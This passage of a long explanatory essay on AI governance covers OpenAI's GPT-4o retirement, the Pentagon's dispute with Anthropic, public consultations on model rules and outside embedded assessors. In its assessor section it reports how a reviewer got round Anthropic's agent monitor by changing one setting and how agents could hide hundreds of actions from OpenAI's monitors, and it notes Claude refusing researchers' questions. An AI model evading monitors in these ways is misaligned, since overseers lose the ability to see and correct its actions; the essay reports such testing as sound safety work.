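Users had less success the second time. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Many users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Although that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, enough for a loud protest, losing them would not threaten OpenAI's revenue.

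Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Business customers also did slightly better than ordinary subscribers. OpenAI was removing the main GPT-5 models from ChatGPT at the same time as GPT-4o, but Enterprise workspaces could keep using those GPT-5 models until 19 February, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI then removed GPT-5.1, one of the models shaped partly by user feedback, on 11 March.

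### What user terms allow

Altman's promise of notice was not a contract. The consumer terms that OpenAI introduced for American users in December 2024 let it change the service and the terms. OpenAI must give users at least 30 days' notice before changing the terms in a way that materially disadvantages them. Other changes to the terms apply as soon as OpenAI posts them, and a user who disagrees must stop using the service. The 30-day requirement does not cover retiring a model, so 15 days' warning for GPT-4o seems compatible with these terms.

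Users also agree to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and not to sue as a group. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few are likely to read far enough to learn this. The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap is $240, which is too little to make a difficult case worthwhile. The law may not allow the cap to apply to every kind of harm.

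If OpenAI suspends an account by mistake, the user can appeal to OpenAI's own support team, but the terms provide no outside body that could overrule that team. Users have some ability to learn about changes and a way to be heard, but they cannot block a change or amend the rules.

Someone who has never accepted the terms cannot punish the company by cancelling, but unlike a user, she has not given up her right to go to court or to join other victims in a lawsuit.

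### The Pentagon's demands

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later tried to agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

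In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a request from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove those limits, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, drawing on Al Jazeera. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's military contracts, and it could now also bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Claude.

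The Pentagon and Anthropic both had serious arguments. A commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, when lives may depend on it, and an elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it may carry out. In Anthropic's favor, the law may permit uses that AI systems are too unreliable to perform safely, and legislators may not have anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Neither side consulted the people under surveillance, who would bear much of the harm from a mistake.

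The sides also describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic has defended. He may have been describing Anthropic's standard terms rather than what it offered the military, but the public has no agreed text to check either account against.

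The Pentagon could not easily leave Anthropic. Hirschman noted that a firm loses its investment in working with a specialised supplier if it switches, which makes arguing more attractive than leaving. Claude was already in use in classified systems when the talks failed, and CNBC reported that the military used it in the war with Iran even after that. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the designation, to end all its activities with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

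### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first law covers only the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Mondaq reports that her permanent injunction still stands.

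Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

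Some of the evidence was thin. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The majority also attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to its public statements, although Judge Lin had found retaliation on the same facts.

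The Washington ruling matters to every developer that sells to the US government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, on the court's reading, a supplier's own limits on use can count as a supply chain risk. A developer that keeps such limits may therefore lose business with other contractors as well as its government contract. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when the Pentagon's contracting officers tell them to in writing, and the order covers only their work for the department.

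On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation remains in force. When asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not for war or supply chain activities, which leaves room for other uses.

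### How much the Pentagon's bargaining power achieved

Anthropic kept the two limits that the Pentagon wanted changed, so even this customer lacked effective power over the company's rules on permitted uses. The Pentagon could, however, make the limits expensive. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, an estimate that no court has confirmed. Its November listing nevertheless raised about 400 times the value of its 2025 contract with the Pentagon. A smaller developer with the same contract might have given way.

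Most of the pressure came from the Pentagon being part of the government. Any customer can cancel a contract, and a large bank could also require its suppliers to avoid Claude. But a bank could not invoke a national security law or expect judges to defer to its view of what counts as a threat. The case is therefore better evidence of what a state can do to a supplier than of what large customers in general can do.

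Large customers still have an advantage over scattered users in negotiating contract terms. Suppose removing a restriction is worth $50 million to one buyer, while keeping it is worth $5 to each of ten million other people. The totals are equal, but the buyer will pay lawyers to negotiate for months, while hardly anyone else will write a letter over $5. The buyer also deals with the supplier directly and can ask for precise wording. Subscribers can show their anger, but they have no agreed representative who can accept an offer.

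That advantage can also work in favor of safeguards. A hospital that would be liable for a chatbot's bad advice has good reason to ask for stricter limits on medical answers. Buyers are likely to want protection from harms they would bear themselves, and to resist restrictions that mainly protect others. In military surveillance, for example, the buyer gets the information while the people watched lose their privacy.

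### Users who cancelled over a military contract

At the end of February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified military systems. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on 28 February than the day before. Anthropic's Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store.

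A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their agreement that barred the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that he had rushed the original announcement. The amendment shows that ordinary users can affect rules on permitted uses as well as products, because it made one of those rules stricter.

It is hard to tell how much the users contributed. Deleting a free app costs OpenAI much less than cancelling a subscription, and a one-day jump may soon fade. OpenAI's employees, the press and legal experts were also criticising the agreement, and they could explain which words were missing, which users could not do just by deleting the app. The Pentagon also had to accept the new wording, and might have refused if the amendment had ruled out something it was determined to do.

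## Public consultations run by developers

A consultation can include people who have never used a model, whereas only customers can cancel. Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked samples of the public how AI systems should behave. The companies themselves decided what to do with the answers, a few of which have ended up in their rules.

### Who should be asked

The usual argument for consulting outsiders is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. For example, if a developer holds back a dangerous model, the people it would have hurt are unaffected on a narrow reading, so they had no claim to take part in the decision. Goodin concluded that the principle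 must cover everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome. Taken strictly, this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything, whereas Ostrom's fishers, who helped change the rules they lived under, knew who belonged to their group.

A developer can consult only a small fraction of the people its rules affect, so it matters whom it chooses. Suppose a rule would mainly harm 1% of the population. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of them, and the other 990 could outvote them without noticing. People chosen only from the group at risk would understand the harm much better, but they could not claim to speak for anyone else.

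Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public also needs a right to contest decisions others make. This right works better when it is unclear who the public is, because people with a grievance can come forward and nobody has to list everyone affected in advance. They need to be able to organise, complain to someone independent of the company, and get information from sources other than the company. The coalition that challenged OpenAI's restructuring could complain to two attorneys general. But the public cannot contest a secret test in advance, and a right to complain afterwards would not help people killed by an engineered pandemic.

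### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles, so in 2023 the company tried asking the public instead. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say in technology. Anthropic's paper *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the two organizations asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

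A survey company recruited participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race, according to the later paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in trial runs had sent in off-topic statements. This screening made the answers more usable, but it excluded people who hear little about AI and may still be harmed by it.

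The 1,002 participants used Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions, to vote on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, abuse, nonsense and anything that a change to the constitution could not achieve, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), meant to stop a majority from overruling a minority. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, by how they had voted. The score of a statement s is

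GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s),

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of 800 people in group A agree and 50% of 200 people in group B do. Overall support is 86%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The researchers ended up accepting statements with scores of about 0.723 or more. If both groups liked a statement equally, just over 85% of each had to agree.

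The researchers chose that cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public ideas until they also had 95, so that the two documents would be comparable in training. The cut-off therefore doesn't reflect a view about how much agreement is enough. If the employees had written a longer constitution, the public one would have included less popular ideas.

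The score also filters out statements on which the groups disagree, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model still has to answer questions on which those values conflict, so the developer still had to make those hard choices.

About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also doubted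 that outsiders could have trained such models without close help from the method's developers, so a public that writes a constitution still depends on the company to apply it.

In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this exercise. The participants therefore influenced at least one rule used in a product, though Anthropic decided which of their ideas to adopt.

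### Grants and forums

OpenAI began in May 2023 by announcing ten grants of $100,000 each for others to experiment with democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave. It said it did not intend the results to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, OpenAI's account of a discussion with the Collective Intelligence Project's founders, presents the grants as a way to find new methods. The grants led OpenAI to set up a small internal team on collective alignment, its name for research on public input.

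In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. The survey included questions on whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve their answers and whether they should behave like humans. Participants were generally willing to accept both practices if users knew about them.

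This format lets people change their minds after hearing about drawbacks they had not considered, which Polis votes and ordinary surveys don't do well. But whoever writes the briefing material and picks the experts has considerable influence over the discussion.

### How OpenAI used its 2025 survey

OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it revised its Model Spec in February 2025, a version announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August it published a fuller consultation, *Collective alignment* (2025), for which it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

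OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts it had selected, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, gave reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer, but did not read or vote on the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

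Some of the 80% agreement may reflect the ranking model's earlier training rather than the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, and that the Model Spec leaves much open to interpretation. The figure also doesn't cover matters on which OpenAI wrote no prompts.

OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated process to turn disagreements into proposals. The researcher could infer things the automated process missed, such as that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted, deferred or rejected each proposal, and the company did not show participants the final wording. Two commercial summaries of the announcement, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), give the main outcomes.

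| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Disagreements showed that the rule was unclear | Adopted a clarification that it is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician, if not manipulative |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
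| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted it | Deferred for more research and product work |

OpenAI's rejection of the participants' preference is easy to defend. The participants ranked four answers to one prompt as users, so they saw a useful piece of writing. The harm comes from sending millions of such messages to voters who took no part in the survey, and OpenAI was protecting those voters. But the same reasoning could justify rejecting almost any proposal, since the company can always point to a wider risk that the participants did not consider.

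The survey did little to settle OpenAI's policy on erotica. Sam Altman announced the feature two months later, when people were reportedly spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from it after technical problems in testing and concentrating on business customers, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The survey participants' support had not changed between the two decisions. Product problems and revenue explain both decisions better than public input does.

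In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers released a public dataset of the criteria that participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria after cleaning, and many of the criteria conflict. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

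They also tested whether the criteria predict what people prefer. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A summary of public opinion can therefore describe a group fairly well and still be wrong about many of its members.

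### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA notes that the change followed scrutiny of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI published the values, it invited opinions on them and the trade-offs between them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Neither outlet mentions an earlier consultation, and anyone who objects must now persuade OpenAI to change a text it has already adopted.

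One change to OpenAI's Model Spec deserved such a consultation. The Model Spec tells models to control and communicate the side effects of their actions. OpenAI moved this principle from the highest level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the default rules, which users can change. The absolute prohibitions stayed the same. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regretted the move but reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even if the change is small, most of the people it might expose to harm are not the users who can now change the rule, and a sample chosen to represent bystanders could have asked OpenAI to explain it.

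### Thresholds, pauses and releases

None of these exercises covered when a model is too dangerous to train or release. The Anthropic project sought rules for a chatbot, and its moderators removed statements that a new constitution could not put into effect. They would probably have deleted "The company should stop training if it cannot control the model" as irrelevant, however many people agreed with it. OpenAI built its 2025 prompts from twelve principles in the Model Spec, which Hitzig and colleagues list. All twelve concern how a model should answer, and they include being empathetic, expressing uncertainty and refusing politely.

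OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of its hierarchy of instructions, especially changes to its own platform rules. Public input was therefore most likely to affect lower-level instructions, where less was at stake.

OpenAI revised the release rules in its safety policy in April 2025, four months before it published its survey results. According to Fortune, the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI is not known to have surveyed the public on that revision. Anthropic has not reported any public consultation on its removal of its general pause commitment in February 2026.

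Pollsters have asked about the missing subject in general terms. In 2025 Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, asked American adults whether the government should prioritise keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules. They chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough, while 21% said too far.

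The Gallup result is more informative because the question includes a downside. But the question doesn't specify how large the downside is, and whether a delay is worthwhile depends on that. Neither poll covered who should decide inside a company, or what should happen if only one developer slowed down. The polls are good evidence that Americans want caution in principle, but they don't support any particular threshold.

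A developer could ask a forum like Meta's how much risk is acceptable and in return for what, though a random sample of adults cannot judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons. The question might be: "A new model could speed up drug research. Experts think there is a 1 in 200 chance that releasing it now, instead of in six months, leads to a disaster that kills thousands of people. Should the company wait?" Participants could hear from patients and security researchers, then answer again with the chance changed to 1 in 2,000. Their answers would be a better guide to what the public would accept than the company's own guess, though they would not establish which chance is the right one.

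### Legitimacy without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had studied public involvement in American city planning, described a ladder of participation with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Consultation is on the middle rungs, where people can speak but cannot make anyone act. Cohen and Suzor make the same complaint about AI developers, warning that a company chooses the questions, judges which answers are feasible, and can then claim that it considered all sides. They cite Delgado and colleagues (2023), who found that consultation in participatory AI often covers only parts of a system, such as its interface or a single policy.

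Interviews with people in the industry support the criticism. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that participation was expensive, scattered between teams and hard to plan for technology without a clear use. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. They concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

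The researchers interviewed only twelve people, found through their own networks and through an existing interest in the subject. If anything, this should have made the results more favourable, because companies with nobody interested in participation were less likely to appear. The interviews also took place before the consultations at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they cannot show how much effect those consultations had.

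Developers can answer that consultations improve the rules even if they transfer no power. The disability principle is the best example, since a company's staff may not think of something that matters a great deal to other people. OpenAI's clarification on political content is a more modest example. People are also the best judges of their own preferences about tone, privacy and fairness. A company that had to obey every survey might run fewer of them or ask only safe questions.

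That answer is convincing for model behaviour, where the developer often wants to know what people like and benefits from providing it. It is much weaker when people want something that would cost the company money. No known change that followed from these consultations was expensive for the developer or blocked a product it wanted to launch. The participants gained some power to be heard, and the published datasets and results gave everyone else some power to know, but neither group could block, amend or enforce anything.

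A larger sample makes an estimate of public opinion more precise, but the precision is of little use if the developer has not asked about the decision that matters. An estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen people is usually within about three percentage points of the true figure, and one from 10,000 is within about one.

### Making a consultation binding

OpenAI already gave reasons for rejecting or deferring the two proposals in the table. It did so voluntarily, after it had decided, and nobody outside could send the decision back. A developer that wanted to be bound could promise more, ideally in a contract or charter that it could not amend alone:

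- to publish any proposal that would weaken its safety policy at least 60 days before the change takes effect;
- to let an independent organisation choose the participants, write the questions and brief them;
- to answer every recommendation that wins, say, two-thirds support, with reasons and the evidence behind them;
- to keep the old rule in force until it has answered.

American regulators already have a duty of this kind. The SEC had to invite comments before it could abolish Rule 14a-8, and a court can set aside a regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection. The duty doesn't stop an agency from doing what it planned, but it makes a badly reasoned decision riskier.

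If these terms had applied to Anthropic in early 2026, the public would have seen the plan to drop the pause commitment two months before it took effect. Participants could have asked why the company needed to drop the whole commitment instead of keeping a pause of fixed length. Anthropic would have had to answer before the old rule lapsed, but it could still have gone ahead with the plan. To give participants effective power, the developer would have to accept a further condition, such as needing a guardian body's consent to override a two-thirds recommendation.

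These terms would have drawbacks. Two months is a long time in AI development, so tighter rules should be able to take effect at once, and the developer would need some exception for mistakes that make a rule unworkable. Rivals and campaign groups would lobby the organisation that ran the process. Recommendations would also conflict, as the participants did over Senegal, and somebody would have to decide whether the developer's replies addressed the substance of the recommendations. A developer cannot credibly judge its own replies, and a randomly chosen group of citizens would usually lack the access to check whether the developer's evidence was true.

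## Outside assessors and oversight boards

An outside assessor with access to a developer's models and records could check evidence that a panel of citizens would have to take on trust, and so find out whether the developer's safety claims are true. An oversight board decides whether the developer's conduct meets a standard. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors catch 95% of the dangerous actions its AI agents attempt, an assessor can test that figure and a board can rule on whether it is high enough.

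Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors into their offices in 2026. The best-known oversight board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, and two of its members have proposed a similar body for AI.

### Testing from outside and from inside

Outside assessors have mostly tested models through an API, as software developers use them. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. This kind of test can show what a model can do, but not whether the company monitors its own agents.

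An embedded assessor works inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues date the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing one setting was enough to avoid it. Someone without access to Anthropic's infrastructure would have struggled to find that flaw.

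OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, alongside the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors were not free to disclose the redactions.

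On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside reviewers ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The pledges left the terms to private negotiation. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what assessors could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

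The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the details a company most wants to hide, such as how it trains a model, can also reveal a danger.

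Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

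METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic plans a middle level for assessors who receive less information but can publish without approval, and a lowest level for narrow studies that need its approval. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is at the lowest level, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is still working out terms with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

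By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of the August risk report. These reviews continue a series METR began in 2025, before the embedded programme, so they do not show how Anthropic will react when the embedded team finds something embarrassing.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The blogger TheZvi, who quotes the terms at length, notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's pledge. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's two most developed arrangements.

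| Developer and assessor | Scope and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices; ongoing | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
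| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider test of its monitors is not yet settled | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

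Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off during a training run. Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It must either confirm the claim independently, perhaps from logs, or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing. These rules protect OpenAI from the publication of office rumours. But an engineer who knows that her employer will have to confirm her story may prefer not to tell it, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over contacts with outsiders.

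### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Many researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read employees' Slack conversations and that only two seem able to interview staff. If an employee not approved by OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the promise "an awkward overpromise", quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

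OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots. Even the word "employee" is imprecise, since most employees of a large company cannot open every file. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean parity with staff who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment research. But even without an industry standard, it is clear that such staff can read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking permission. Anthropic had also agreed to much broader terms with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI had a precedent to follow.

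Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote.

More importantly, TheZvi notes that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if Apollo correctly concluded that OpenAI's monitors detect deception, OpenAI could still fail to run them on the next ExploitGym. An assessor who wasn't confined to an agreed list of models and people might have learned of the agents' message board before the breach.

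Anthropic's programme covers company practices, but its size is a limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But headcount alone is a poor guide. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps as few as two resident inspectors at a power plant. Two can manage because a reactor changes slowly and they have detailed rules on what to look for. They also work for an agency that can shut the plant, and the plant's owner does not choose them. Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but METR has no such authority and works at Anthropic by invitation.

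### Who pays, and what follows a bad finding

An assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to soften its conclusions. METR avoids this by taking no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

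Accenture's position is harder to defend. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, and conceded that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), agreeing that assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition.

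OpenAI's payment terms with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire are not publicly known. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but TheZvi still thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Neither developer has promised to stop a training run or release if an assessor objects. After the summer exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

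Charnock and colleagues suggest a series of steps that would make a bad finding harder to ignore. A named senior employee would have to respond to it, and the developer would publish which recommendations it accepted and when it would carry them out. Serious unresolved concerns would go to a body such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to a government. The assessors would remain on site and could test the fixes. The people who bear the consequences of the developer's decisions would know much more than they do now, but the power to block those decisions would still belong to the committee or government that received the finding.

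### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, published a charter for its Oversight Board in 2019, and the Board issued its first decisions in January 2021. The company picked four co-chairs, then chose the other original members jointly with them. A committee of members now selects candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Members include law professors, journalists and former politicians from many countries. They serve up to three terms of three years, and the trustees cannot remove them for how they decide a case.

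Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cancelling the Board's budget. But Meta decides whether to provide more when the money runs out.

A case usually goes through these steps:

1. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta asks the Board to review the decision. Meta can also refer cases itself.
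2. A committee of members selects a few difficult cases with wide importance. By the end of 2021 users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the Board had decided 20 cases.
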